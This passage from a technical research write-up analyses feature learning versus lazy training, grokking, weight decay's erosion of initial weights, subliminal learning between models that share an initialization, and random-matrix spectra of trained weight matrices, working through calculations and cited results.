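Yang and colleagues extend it to nonlinear networks, later training steps and batches of examples, provided the batch size does not grow with the width. A network could meet their definition of feature learning with smaller updates in some layers. For example, training only the first layer could change the features passed through the rest. The spectral condition describes the largest updates that remain stable as the width grows.

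A parametrization is a rule for how each layer's initial variance and learning rate depend on width. The maximal update parametrization, or μP, is the one that satisfies the spectral condition. For an n by n hidden matrix trained by gradient descent, it sets the initial standard deviation proportional to 1/√n and uses the same learning rate at every width. In a network with a single output, the last layer starts with standard deviation proportional to 1/n. Under μP, learning rates and similar settings tuned on a narrow model carry over to a wide one.

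The neural tangent parametrization, which produces lazy training, starts the last layer √n times larger than μP does. This makes the gradient at the hidden matrix √n times larger too, but its learning rate is n times smaller, so the hidden update is √n times smaller. Yang and colleagues point out that rescaling the network's output, with a matching change to the learning rate, turns one parametrization into the other.

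### How the update scales with width

The table gives the scaling for an n by n hidden matrix, with constant factors left out.

| | Typical entry | Frobenius norm | Spectral norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| W0 | 1/√n | √n | 1 |
| Update, feature learning (μP) | 1/n | 1 | 1 |
| Update, lazy | 1/n^1.5 | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Feature-learning update relative to W0 | 1/√n | 1/√n | 1 |
| Lazy update relative to W0 | 1/n | 1/n | 1/√n |

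Yang and colleagues tabulate the exponents for W0 and the feature-learning update, and derive the spectral norm of the lazy update. The lazy update's other two exponents follow because its rank is close to one. These exponents agree with the calculation by Geiger and colleagues that each hidden weight moves by about 1/n of its initial size. If all the constants were 1, a feature-learning update at width 4,096 would be about 1.6% of W0 in Frobenius norm, and a lazy one about 0.02%.

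Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on ReLU networks with three weight matrices and widths from 16 to 4,096. They trained each network for 10,000 steps to tell aeroplanes from cars in 200 CIFAR-10 images. Under μP, the relative change in the second layer's features stayed roughly constant as the width grew, and so did the relative change in its weight matrix, measured in spectral norm. Under the neural tangent parametrization, both fell as 1/√n. The weight matrix's relative change in Frobenius norm fell with width even under μP, where the features changed about as much at every width.

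Over a fixed number of steps, even maximal feature learning therefore changes a hidden matrix by a vanishing fraction of its Frobenius norm as the width increases. The total change over T steps is at most T times the largest single step, so relative to W0 it is at most of order T/√n in Frobenius norm. The input matrix is an exception because its fan-in stays fixed as the network gets wider. Its Frobenius and spectral norms therefore scale in the same way, and its relative change need not shrink.

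### Many steps at a fixed width

Real training keeps the width fixed and takes many steps, so T/√n need not be small. Suppose a 4,096-wide matrix with Frobenius norm 64 receives 100,000 rank-one updates of norm 0.02, each 1% of its initial spectral norm. The sum of the updates would have a Frobenius norm of about 6, or 10% of W0's, if they were uncorrelated, and 2,000 if they all pointed the same way. The scaling argument doesn't determine where between these figures a real training run ends up.

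The total change can also be large in Frobenius norm without being unusually large in spectral norm. For example, the sum of 1,024 rank-one changes of norm 2 has a spectral norm of only 2 if their input directions are mutually perpendicular and their output directions are too. Its Frobenius norm is 64, as large as that of W0. If the sum is unrelated to W0, the cosine between the initial and final matrices drops to about 0.7.

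The experiment by Yang and colleagues is a weak test of this possibility. The networks trained for many steps, but all on the same 200 images, which at large widths provide far fewer directions than the matrix has. A language model trained on trillions of words has many more directions to learn. The optimizer also matters. Muon's updates have nearly equal singular values, so an update that matches W0 in spectral norm is also comparable to it in Frobenius norm at any width.

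### Output scale, learning rate and alignment

The learning rate, like the width, the output scale and the initial weights, affects whether training is lazy or learns features. In *Three Mechanisms of Feature Learning in a Linear Network*, Xu and Ziyin (2024) exactly solved the training of a linear network with one hidden layer, for data that lies along a single direction. The squared learning speed is the sum of two terms, one that grows with the target and the learning rates, and one that depends on the input, the initial weights and the learning rates but not on the target. Training is lazy when the second term dominates. Xu and Ziyin showed that for any scale of initialization, a suitable output scale and learning rate can put the network in the feature-learning regime.

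Experiments tested this on CIFAR-10 with two-layer ReLU networks. Moving a He-initialized network into the feature-learning regime raised its test accuracy by about 5%. For three lazy set-ups, the theory predicted that the relative distance from initialization would fall as the width to the power −0.5, −1 and −2. The measured exponents were −0.47, −1.08 and −1.93. In the feature-learning regime, the predicted exponent is zero. This does not conflict with the table above, because a two-layer network has no n by n hidden matrix.

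Both experiments support the infinite-width predictions at practical widths, but only in small fully connected networks. They are of little help in estimating the constants in a large transformer. At a width of a few thousand, a constant factor of 10 or 20 would turn a 1.6% change into one of 16% or 32%.

Xu and Ziyin's solution also gives a way to recognize feature learning without measuring distance. When the weights are random and independent, the vector of weights into the hidden layer is almost perpendicular to the vector out of it. They stay nearly perpendicular in lazy training, but in feature learning the angle between them changes by an amount that does not vanish as width grows. A four-layer ReLU network trained on handwritten digits showed the same growing alignment between consecutive layers, except when its initial weights were large. Yang and colleagues found that the last layer's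 alignment with its incoming features grew from about 1/√n to a constant under μP. An analysis that treats the layers as independent would miss this alignment, even if each matrix still looked random on its own.

### Balance between layers

Two networks can start with the same overall scale but divide it differently between their layers. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, worked out the consequences in a network with one linear hidden neuron, f(x) = a · (w · x). The output depends only on the product a·w, so the gradients satisfy

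a · ∂L/∂a = w · ∂L/∂w,

where L is the loss. With equal learning rates and very small steps, a² and ‖w‖² therefore change at the same rate, and the difference

δ = a² − ‖w‖²

keeps its initial value throughout training. With unequal learning rates, the conserved quantity is the learning rate of w times a², minus the learning rate of a times ‖w‖².

If δ is large and positive, most of the learning happens in w. The tangent kernel depends mainly on a, which hardly changes, so training is lazy. If δ is zero, both layers learn at similar speeds and the kernel changes. If δ is large and negative, the network is lazy at first, quickly fitting what it can by changing a alone, and learns features only later, as w slowly turns towards the right direction.

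In *From Lazy to Rich*, Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024) extended exact solutions of this kind to two-layer linear networks with several outputs. They confirmed that a difference in scale between layers can make training lazy even when the overall scale is small. They also proved that a common random initialization approaches their balance condition as the network gets wider.

ReLU networks behave differently when the early layer learns faster. Changing the direction of a neuron's incoming weights changes which inputs activate it, and therefore changes the kernel. Kunin and colleagues found that at small overall scale such networks learned features rapidly, with large changes in which neurons were active but little movement in parameter space. When the later layer learned faster, the networks moved much further from their initial weights and learned features only after a delay. Ranking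 these networks' feature learning by distance from W0 would therefore have given the wrong order. The conservation law is exact only for infinitely small steps without noise, so ordinary training breaks it.

### Grokking as a change of regime

Some networks move from one regime to the other during training. In grokking, a network fits its training examples early but performs badly on new ones until it starts to generalize, often much later. The standard example is modular addition, where the network trains on only some of the possible pairs (a, b) and learns to compute the remainder when a + b is divided by a number p.

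In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose that the network first fits the training set with its initial features and learns better ones later. They studied a two-layer network whose target was the square of one hidden direction in a D-dimensional input. The network's initial kernel favours linear functions and needs about D² examples to learn this target, while a network that learns features needs only about D. With a number of examples between these, the network can fit the training data using its initial features but cannot generalize until it learns better ones. In the experiment, the test loss first rose while the network was fitting a linear function, then fell as the weights began to align with the hidden direction.

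This account predicts that grokking depends on how lazy the network is. Kumar and colleagues tested this by varying the output scale α. Increasing α lengthened the delay, and decreasing it removed the delay. The same adjustment worked for handwritten digits and for a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition. Kunin and colleagues shortened the delay in a one-layer transformer by reducing the initial variance of its token embeddings, which made up less than 6% of its parameters. *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025) treats grokking as a special case of poor initialization, in which the weights start too large relative to the target.

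An older explanation attributes grokking to weight decay, which shrinks the weights until the network reaches a simpler solution. Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) made part of this precise in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*. They proved that when weight decay has a very small strength λ, training first follows nearly the same path as it would without weight decay and reaches a set of solutions that fit the data. After a time of about 1/λ, it drifts along this set towards smaller weights. The theorem does not imply that smaller weights generalize better, and it excludes classification problems in which the weights would grow forever without weight decay. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) describes a proof by Lyu and colleagues that large initial weights and small weight decay produce a sharp change from lazy to feature learning in a broad class of networks.

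But weight decay cannot be the whole explanation. Kumar and colleagues observed grokking under plain gradient descent without weight decay, in both modular arithmetic and a regression task, while the weight norm increased. The regression result is a counterexample to a claim by Boursier and colleagues, who wrote that, to their knowledge, regression could not show grokking without weight decay.

With weight decay, the weights move a long way. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) tracked 14 runs with a clear delay and found that the norm was lower at generalization than at memorization in all of them, with a median ratio of 0.42. By the triangle inequality, a network with that ratio must have moved at least 58% of its memorization norm. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) measured the distance directly and found it was about 70%. Both figures describe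 movement from the memorizing weights, not from W0. Kumar and colleagues measured relative distance from W0 in their regression task and found that it depended on the output scale multiplied by the square of the initial weight scale.

*What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still described it as unclear whether the falling norm causes the network to generalize. Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* by holding the norm fixed during training. Without this intervention, the norm in their small networks for modular addition with p = 59 rose during memorization and then fell, and the networks generalized at a norm between 54.8 and 56.4 for every training-set size they tried. Networks held at other norms throughout training also generalized, so this range is not a required threshold, but the norm affected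 how long they took. Their fitted law implies that holding the norm 10% higher roughly doubles the time to generalize.

Normalization layers altered this effect, because they separate the size of the weights from the size of the output. Most current language models use such layers, so the law may not apply to them. A norm can also shrink without the network learning new features, since shrinking all the weights of a ReLU network without biases only rescales its output. Truong and colleagues found that the embeddings became concentrated on a few frequencies as the norm fell. Networks use such frequencies to do modular addition, so this is better evidence of feature learning, but it does not establish that the falling norm caused that learning.

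### Objections to the two-regime picture

In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that dividing training into lazy and rich hides important differences in how networks learn features. They look at the cloud of activity that each class of inputs produces in a layer. Their main measure, manifold capacity, is higher when the clouds can still be separated after a random projection to fewer dimensions. A network can increase it by shrinking the clouds or making them vary in fewer directions. In their two-layer networks, moderately rich training did both, while very rich training let the clouds grow again in exchange for a further reduction in dimension.

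They also object to using weight change as a measure of learned features. In recurrent networks trained on neuroscience tasks, capacity increased more from a low-rank initialization than from a high-rank one, consistent with earlier findings based on weight change. But all the networks finished with about the same capacity. Those that changed less had started with more useful features, which distance from W0 does not capture.

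More feature learning sometimes made a network's features less useful for new classes. Chou and colleagues trained image networks on CIFAR-10, then fitted a linear classifier on the last layer's features for CIFAR-100, which has different classes. Accuracy on the new classes rose as training became richer but dropped sharply in the richest setting, even though accuracy on CIFAR-10 did not. These results don't undermine the lazy limit as a mathematical description, but they show that we can infer little about which features a network has learned, or how well they will work on other data, just from knowing that it has left that limit.

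## How long the starting values persist under weight decay

Over a limited number of steps, a wide network can learn features while its weights stay close to their starting values W0 in Frobenius norm. But most large models train with weight decay, which shrinks the starting values by a small fraction at each step, so almost nothing of them remains after a long enough run. The fraction that remains can be calculated from the learning rates, the decay strength and the number of steps alone.

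### The surviving share of W0

In its usual "decoupled" form, weight decay acts separately from the gradient. Let U_t be the update that the optimizer computes at step t, η_t the learning rate and λ the decay strength. One step is then

W_t = (1 − η_t λ) · W_{t−1} − η_t · U_t.

AdamW, the standard version of Adam with weight decay, has this form. Two steps give

W_2 = (1 − η_2 λ)(1 − η_1 λ) · W0 − (1 − η_2 λ) · η_1 U_1 − η_2 U_2,

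and the pattern continues. After T steps,

W_T = c_0 · W0 − Σ c_t · η_t U_t,

where c_t is the product of (1 − η_s λ) over all steps s after step t. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used this decomposition to study how language models forget their training data. It is exact, and it holds for any optimizer because it makes no assumption about U_t.

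The coefficient c_0 is the fraction of W0 that survives. For small x, log(1 − x) is very close to −x, so

c_0 ≈ exp(−λ · Σ η_t).

If the decay strength is 0.1 and the learning rate falls along a cosine curve from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, the mean learning rate is 1.65 × 10⁻⁴. A run of 50,000 steps then has an exponent of 0.825 and leaves about 44% of W0, while a run of 500,000 steps has an exponent of 8.25 and leaves about 0.03%. At the mean rate, half of W0 decays in 42,000 steps and 99% in about 280,000.

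For the 4,096-wide matrix with a starting Frobenius norm of 64, the surviving part of W0 has a norm of 28 after 50,000 steps and 0.017 after 500,000. If the updates bring the total norm back to 64 and are unrelated to W0, the cosine between the initial and final matrices equals c_0. That is 0.44 for the shorter run and about 0.0003 for the longer one, which is practically indistinguishable from the chance value of around 0.0002.

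However, the cosine will be higher than c_0 suggests if the updates partly point along W0, for instance because all the weights in a layer grow in proportion. The coefficient c_0 measures only how much of the original values remains, and excludes anything training has added in the same direction.

### Decay in actual training runs

Bordt and colleagues calculated these coefficients for three language models. In their own model with 124 million parameters, part of the initialization survived to the end of training. In OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the updates from the first 40% of training had decayed to practically zero by the end. In Meta's Llama 3 405B, the updates from the first 10% had decayed as much, assuming a decay strength of 0.1. W0 goes through every shrinking step, so its coefficient is smaller than that of any update. Almost none of the starting values can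 therefore remain in the larger two models, at least in the weights that decay applies to.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (Han, Bordt and colleagues, 2026) reports that a decay strength of 0.1 is still a common default, but that larger values often work better. For models with up to 4 billion parameters trained on 20 tokens (words or word pieces) per parameter, strengths between 0.5 and 1.0 gave the lowest validation loss, and 1.0 gave the best reasoning performance after fine-tuning. With 140 tokens per parameter, 0.1 gave the lowest validation loss, but 0.3 was better after fine-tuning. Raising the strength tenfold raises c_0 to the tenth power. A 50,000-step run at strength 1.0 therefore loses as much of W0 as a 500,000-step run at 0.1.

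The optimizer matters because the decay strength acts only through its product with the learning rate. Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, trained transformers using Muon with a learning rate of 0.01, about 60 times the mean learning rate in the example above. At that rate, a decay strength of 0.1 would cut W0 to 37% of its size in 1,000 steps. They applied decay for part of training, then switched it off. The table compares their schedules with the AdamW example.

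| Run | Exponent | W0 remaining |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW example, 50,000 steps, decay 0.1 | 0.825 | 44% |
| AdamW example, 50,000 steps, decay 0.3 | 2.5 | 8% |
| AdamW example, 50,000 steps, decay 1.0 | 8.25 | 0.03% |
| AdamW example, 500,000 steps, decay 0.1 | 8.25 | 0.03% |
| Muon, 162M parameters, three schedules with matched total decay | 2.1 | 12% |
| Muon, 1.4B parameters, decay 0.15 for 44% of 28,000 steps | 18.5 | 0.000001% |

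The three matched schedules spread the same total decay over 700 to 3,564 steps. All of them leave 12% of W0, but the longest improved the final loss more than twice as much as the shortest. Arefin and colleagues point out that matching the total decay fixes how much the initial weights shrink, but not how much the later updates shrink. They also applied no decay to the embeddings or the output layer, so c_0 stays at exactly 1 there, and a single figure for the whole network can hide this difference between layers.

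### Growing weights and normalized layers

Without decay, c_0 is always 1 and all of W0 remains in the sum, but the total of the updates can still grow much larger than W0. Suppose each update has 1% of the norm of W0, and all the updates are perpendicular to W0 and to each other. After t steps the squared norm has grown by a factor of 1 + t/10,000, and the cosine with W0 is one over the square root of that factor. The cosine is 0.71 after 10,000 steps, 0.30 after 100,000 and 0.10 after a million. It falls as a power of time, whereas with decay the starting direction fades exponentially.

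When Arefin and colleagues switched off weight decay in the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained with Muon, its weight norms were 12–16% of those in a matching run without decay. The weights then grew, and by the end of training their norms were 60–66% of those in the matching run. This growth came from new updates, because the coefficient of W0 had already fallen to about one part in a hundred million when decay stopped.

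Many layers feed into a normalization step that rescales their output to a standard size, so multiplying such a layer's weights by a positive constant leaves the network's function unchanged. Shrinking W0 to 0.03% of its size would therefore have no effect by itself. Decay still matters for these layers because it makes each later update larger relative to the weights, and the updates turn the matrix away from its starting direction.

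The rate of turning follows from a short calculation. Since the loss doesn't depend on the scale of W, its gradient is perpendicular to W. A perpendicular update of length η‖U‖ adds η²‖U‖² to the squared norm, while decay removes about 2ηλ‖W‖². The two balance when

η‖U‖ / ‖W‖ = √(2ηλ),

which is about 0.6% per step for the mean learning rate and decay in the AdamW example. Once the norm has settled, the cosine with W0 falls in proportion to the surviving coefficient, provided the updates are otherwise unrelated to W0. The coefficient is then a reasonable guide to how much of the starting direction remains, even though the shrinkage alone would not have changed the direction at all. Adam's updates are not exactly perpendicular to the weights, so for Adam this is only an approximation.

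### Measured directions of training paths

Singh, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Directionality of Optimization Trajectories in Neural Networks*, treated all of a network's weights as one long vector and compared its direction at many points during training. For a ResNet-50 image classifier, the average cosine similarity over all pairs of checkpoints, including the initialization, was 0.76 with a standard training recipe, 0.93 without weight decay, and 0.98 without weight decay or momentum. Most of the turning happened in the first 30 of 90 passes through the data, although the weights kept moving after that. Removing both weight decay and momentum also reduced accuracy by about 8 percentage points.

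Singh and colleagues also examined Pythia, a family of openly released language models. The angle between the initial and current weights shrank steadily as model size increased from 70 million to 12 billion parameters. Neither the weight norm nor the distance from initialization showed such a consistent trend. They attribute the smaller angle to width, because the relative Frobenius change vanishes in the infinite-width limit even under μP, so the weights there stay aligned with their initialization.

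The Pythia result is the most direct evidence here that a large trained language model can keep much of its starting direction, but it may not hold for other models. Larger models usually train at lower learning rates, which reduce both the updates and the decay, so width may not be the only cause. Bordt and colleagues found that early updates had vanished in models that had gone through much more cumulative decay than their small one. The width argument also does not cover the case where the number of training steps grows without limit.

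A cosine over all the weights can also include weights that didn't start at random values. In a standard transformer block of width d, the squares of the roughly 12d² matrix weights sum to about 4.8d at a common initial variance of 2/(5d). The block's two normalization layers each have d scaling weights that start at one, which adds 2d, or almost 30% of the total squared norm. If these scaling weights stay near one, they raise the cosine even though they contain none of the random initialization. Measuring the cosine separately for each matrix would avoid this problem.

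### Influence without surviving values

W0 can affect the final network even after weight decay has removed its own values from the weights, because early updates depend on W0 and later updates depend on the weights that the early ones produced. For example, if a single weight w is trained with small steps on the loss (w² − 1)², it ends near +1 from a positive starting value and near −1 from a negative one. With a little weight decay, the starting value's coefficient goes to zero as training continues, but its sign still determines which of the two the weight ends near. In a real network, the initialization may similarly determine which neuron represents which feature.

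A temporary change in training can also have effects long after it ends. When Arefin and colleagues switched off the temporary weight decay in the 1.4-billion-parameter Muon run, it had raised the validation loss by 0.26 nats (a unit of prediction error per token). The run's loss fell below that of the run without decay only after 73% of training, and finished 0.028 nats lower. In smaller models, they traced most of the benefit to smaller weights, which made later steps larger relative to the weights.

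An early contribution to the weights can also stop influencing the model before weight decay removes it. Bordt and colleagues inserted benchmark questions into the training data of their 124-million-parameter model, then continued training with four decay strengths. The model forgot the questions even without decay, and stronger decay made it forget them faster. In every case, it forgot them faster than the coefficients of the corresponding updates shrank. In OLMo-7B, seeing the questions four times raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, but 87% of that gain was gone after 13% of the remaining training. Exposure to new data was important, since forgetting levelled off when the small model trained repeatedly on the same text. These results concern individual examples, and the memory of W0 may behave differently.

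In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network's final accuracy depends on the scale of its initialization. They trained nine-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 25 starting scales between 0.1 and 2.5, with five optimizers, five batch sizes and ten random seeds for each combination. Every run started with a learning rate of 0.001 and lasted 300 passes through the data. They measured memory of the initialization as the difference in mean test accuracy between the best and worst starting scales.

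With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and batches of 128, test accuracy differed by 26.5 percentage points across initialization scales, although every setting fitted more than 99.5% of the training data. Extending training to 5,000 passes over the data left the difference almost unchanged. The difference was 4.3 points with Adam, 4.7 with AdamW and 4.0 with Muon. With SGD, a learning rate of 0.01 and a strong penalty on the weights reduced it to 0.3 points. A well-tuned SGD recipe with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation eliminated the difference and reached 94.2% accuracy.

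Das and colleagues propose that forgetting depends on accumulated quantities other than the number of passes:

- For plain SGD, the quantity is Σ η² divided by the batch size, which measures the effect of noisy steps of finite size.
- For SGD with an explicit weight penalty, it is λ · Σ η, the same exponent that determines c_0.
- For adaptive methods such as Adam, it is Σ η.

When they plotted sensitivity to the starting scale against these sums, the curves for different batch sizes approximately lined up. With the weight penalty, a nominal exponent of 0.94 left a difference of 17.4 points, while 4.7 reduced it to below 1 point. The falling learning rate roughly halves these exponents, so about 60% of W0 would have survived to the end in the first case. In the second, about 10% would have survived, even though the network had practically stopped depending on the starting scale. With plain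 Adam, most of the dependence on the scale disappeared without any decay, and therefore with c_0 equal to 1.

Normalization probably explains part of the contrast between SGD and Adam. In a normalized layer, the gradient shrinks as the weights grow, so the size of an SGD step relative to the weights falls with the square of the starting scale. That relative step is 625 times smaller at a starting scale of 2.5 than at 0.1. Adam largely compensates for the smaller gradient, so its relative step is only about 25 times smaller. The accuracy gap may therefore arise partly because networks that start at large scales take very small steps relative to their weights. Das and colleagues derived their timescales for simple linear networks and present them as principles for organizing the experiments, not as theorems about residual networks.

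Their experiment tested the scale of the random draw, not the particular values drawn. Networks could reach the same accuracy from every starting scale and still depend on their seeds. Li, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Are Born Biased*, tested for traces of the particular draw. Given random text, untrained transformers already predict some tokens more often than others, and which tokens these are depends on the seed. In one untrained model with 1.2 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, a single token was the top prediction for about 10% of random sequences.

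Li and colleagues looked for this bias after training by feeding random inputs to two models and selecting the dimensions of the last hidden layer that had high average values in both. They then tested whether the two models' values on those dimensions were correlated across inputs. Four small language models trained on the same 10 billion tokens in the same order all matched their own initializations, with p-values below 0.01. None of the mismatched pairs they reported passed the test. Trained models still matched their descendants after further training on children's stories or computer code.

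The correlations were weak, so the test shows that the seed leaves a detectable trace, not that it has much effect on what the model does. The test also doesn't distinguish the seed's influence on training from initial values that remain in the weights. Training on 10 billion tokens is short by current standards, so a substantial part of W0 may still have been present. The same test would be more informative on a model where the remaining coefficient on W0 is known to be negligible, as would the experiments that rewind trained networks to their early weights.

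### Subliminal learning

A shared starting point can affect what one model learns from another. In subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues first reported in 2025, a "student" language model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on data the teacher generated, even though the data has no apparent connection to the trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case in which a teacher instructed to be obsessed with cats continues sequences of numbers, and a student trained only on such numbers sometimes shows the same obsession. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 models and Qwen2.5-7B, but not between models with independent initializations.

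Their explanation uses the gradient at the shared starting point. In a simplified version, the student has weights W0 and the teacher has weights W0 + D, where D is small. On an input x, their outputs differ by about ∇f(x; W0) · D. If the student takes one gradient step to imitate the teacher under squared error, its weights change by

η · (∇f(x; W0) · D) · ∇f(x; W0).

The overlap between this change and D is η · (∇f(x; W0) · D)², which cannot be negative. Imitating the teacher on any input therefore never moves the student away from the teacher's weights. It usually moves the student closer, even if the input has nothing to do with the trait. A student with different starting weights has different gradients, so the overlap can be positive or negative.

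Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) showed in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* that subliminal learning does not require a shared initialization, although this argument seemed to suggest that it did. They gave teacher models a preference for an animal, trained student models on the teachers' number sequences, and varied what teacher and student had in common before this stage. In the table, the first figure is the percentage of students whose preference exceeded that of every control model. The second is the median increase, in percentage points, in those students' probability of naming the animal.

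| Teacher and student share | Pythia-160M | OLMo-1B |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 97%; 35.3 | 86%; 9.6 |
| Initialization, but not pretraining data | 47%; 6.0 | 37%; 2.1 |
| Pretraining data, but not initialization | 16%; 1.9 | 48%; 3.4 |
| Neither | 19%; 0.8 | 37%; 2.5 |

For Pythia, "data" means the order of the training data, and for OLMo it means the collection of texts. Transfer was statistically significant in every row, and it occurred even between models of different sizes and architectures. When students learned directly from the teacher's probabilities, pairs that shared a model had no consistent advantage. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights with plain SGD, so the effect doesn't require LoRA's low-rank additions.

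By far the strongest transfer occurred between copies of the same pretrained model, but these shared every weight at the start of fine-tuning, so the result is little evidence of how much of the random W0 survived pretraining. The second row is more relevant. In Pythia, a shared initialization increased transfer even after 143,000 pretraining steps on differently ordered data, which suggests that the particular random draw still mattered. The OLMo models showed no such advantage. The Pythia comparison also relies on few independent initializations, because Tang and colleagues found that the released models' supposedly different weight seeds did not differ, and had to retrain two models themselves.

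### Consequences for an analysis that follows training

A method that treats the final network as a small change to W0 cannot work for a run in which only 0.03% of W0 remains. The spectra of the trained matrices can still look partly random, but after so much decay that randomness would have to come from the updates, not the initialization.

The step-by-step induction that ARC hopes to carry out doesn't need the original values to survive, because ARC would revise its description of the network as the weights change. Weight decay is one of the easier operations to follow, because it multiplies the current weights by a known number. At a learning rate of 1.65 × 10⁻⁴ and a decay strength of 0.1, the final weights are a weighted sum of updates, with most of the weighting on those from about the last 60,000 steps. Those updates are the difficult part to describe, because they depend on the data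 and on the network's current weights.

Such an analysis also couldn't skip the early steps and restart from a fresh random matrix just because the values of W0 had decayed. In the example with the loss (w² − 1)², restarting would lose the sign of w, and that sign decides which minimum training reaches. The analysis could discard W0 only if its description of the current weights kept every effect of W0 that still mattered for later training, and those effects can't be identified from the surviving coefficient.

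## The part of a trained weight matrix that still looks random

Weight decay can remove almost all of the starting values W0 from a weight matrix, and the matrix may still look random. The usual test compares its singular values with those of a purely random matrix. In many trained matrices, most of the singular values match (the bulk), and some are far larger than a random matrix would produce (the outliers). Experiments on image networks and language models show that networks often depend on the bulk, and in some cases training seems to have stored information there, so the outliers may not contain everything the network learned.

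### The Marchenko–Pastur law

The Marchenko–Pastur law gives the singular values of a large matrix whose entries are independent draws with mean zero and the same standard deviation σ. For an n by n matrix they lie between 0 and 2σ√n, and their density at a value ν is

ρ(ν) = √(4σ²n − ν²) / (πσ²n).

With suitable axes, the graph of the density of a random matrix's singular values is a quarter circle. At width 4,096 with σ = 1/64, the singular values range from 0 to 2, and half are below about 0.81. The largest singular value varies by only a few thousandths from one random draw to another, so the upper edge is sharp.

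The singular values of a random rectangular matrix range from σ times the difference between the square roots of its two dimensions to σ times their sum. For a 1,024 by 4,096 matrix with the same σ, they range from 0.5 to 1.5. Because the lower limit is above zero, a trained matrix of this shape can have outliers below the bulk as well as above it.

### When a learned signal shows in the spectrum

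Suppose training adds a rank-one change with singular value θ to a random matrix. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011), in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*, proved that in very large matrices such a change produces an outlier only if θ is above a critical threshold. For a square Gaussian matrix the threshold is σ√n, half the upper edge of the bulk, and the outlier appears at

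ν = θ + σ²n/θ.

In the running example, the threshold is 1, and the formula gives the earlier figure of 2.5 for a change of norm 2. The outlier's direction only approximates the added signal's direction, and the cosine between the two is about 0.87.

A change with θ = 0.9 produces no outlier but can still have a large effect on the output. If an input of length 64 points along the direction that the change responds to, the random part of the matrix contributes a vector of length about 64 to the output, and the change contributes one of length about 58. The output's total length is about 86, so treating the matrix as purely random would underestimate it by about a quarter. A spectrum without outliers therefore doesn't rule out learned structure that matters for the layer's actual inputs.

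### Fitting the law to a trained matrix

Training changes the overall scale of the weights, so a fit has to estimate σ from the trained matrix. The simplest estimate is the standard deviation of all its entries, but outliers inflate this estimate, which moves the predicted edge outwards and can hide weaker outliers. Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, also fitted σ to the bulk alone. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) compares the trained matrix with a randomized version of it. Shuffling the entries, for example, keeps their values but destroys their arrangement. With any of these baselines, a singular value should count as an outlier only if it lies beyond the edge by more than the expected random fluctuation.

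Another test is whether the components of each singular vector look like independent Gaussian draws, as they do in a random matrix. Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2022), in *Boundary between noise and information applied to filtering neural network weight matrices*, applied this test to a fully connected network trained on CIFAR-10. In its first hidden layer, the vectors stopped looking random above a singular value of 2.3, close to the fitted edge of about 2. About 14% of the vectors had singular values above this value.

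The number of outliers depends heavily on the estimate of σ. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 1,519 outliers among the 4,096 singular values of one type of attention matrix in LLaMA-2-7B. To set their threshold, which they describe as approximate, they took σ²n for a square matrix to be half the median squared singular value. With the standard formula for the edge, this gives a threshold of about 1.14 in the running example, where the true edge is 2. About 31% of a purely random matrix's singular values, or some 1,290 out of 4,096, would exceed that threshold. Many of the outliers they counted may therefore be part of the bulk by other studies' definitions.

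A good fit also doesn't prove that the matrix is random noise plus a low-rank signal. *Pruning Deep Neural Networks via the Marchenko–Pastur Distribution* (2026) uses this decomposition as a modelling device to decide how much of a network to remove, without claiming that trained networks have this form.

### Spectra of image networks and language models

Martin and Mahoney trained a network with 512-wide hidden layers on CIFAR-10. In one hidden matrix, the bulk of the spectrum kept roughly its original shape and width, while several outliers appeared above it. The Frobenius norm hardly changed, but the squared spectral norm roughly doubled.

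They arranged spectra like this one into a sequence of phases. The spectrum first looks random, then some singular values gather at the upper edge and separate from it. Later, in what they called the heavy-tailed phase, the bulk spreads into a long tail and no clear edge remains. Extreme regularization can lead to a final phase in which most singular values collapse to zero. An old, small image network had a bulk with a few outliers, but nearly all the larger pretrained networks they examined were heavy-tailed. A heavy-tailed spectrum has no natural place to separate signal from noise.

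A transformer's weight matrices differ by type, so no single phase describes the whole model well. In each attention layer, the query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what it receives from them, and the attention-output matrix writes the result back into the model's main signal. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) examined BERT, an older language model, along with Pythia-410M and Llama 3.1 8B. In all three, query matrices deviated from the random law more than attention-output matrices did. In the middle layers of Pythia and Llama that the paper studied most closely, the query, key and value matrices had large outliers, while the attention-output matrices stayed within the predicted range. Pythia's MLP matrices had outliers at both ends of the spectrum.

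In checkpoints from Pythia's training run, strong outliers emerged in a late layer's value matrix between step 50,000 and the end of training at step 143,000. An early layer ended with fewer and smaller outliers. Staats and colleagues also compared the singular vectors with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. The outlying vectors often lined up with these directions, as one would expect from the form of gradient updates, while vectors from the bulk mostly did not.

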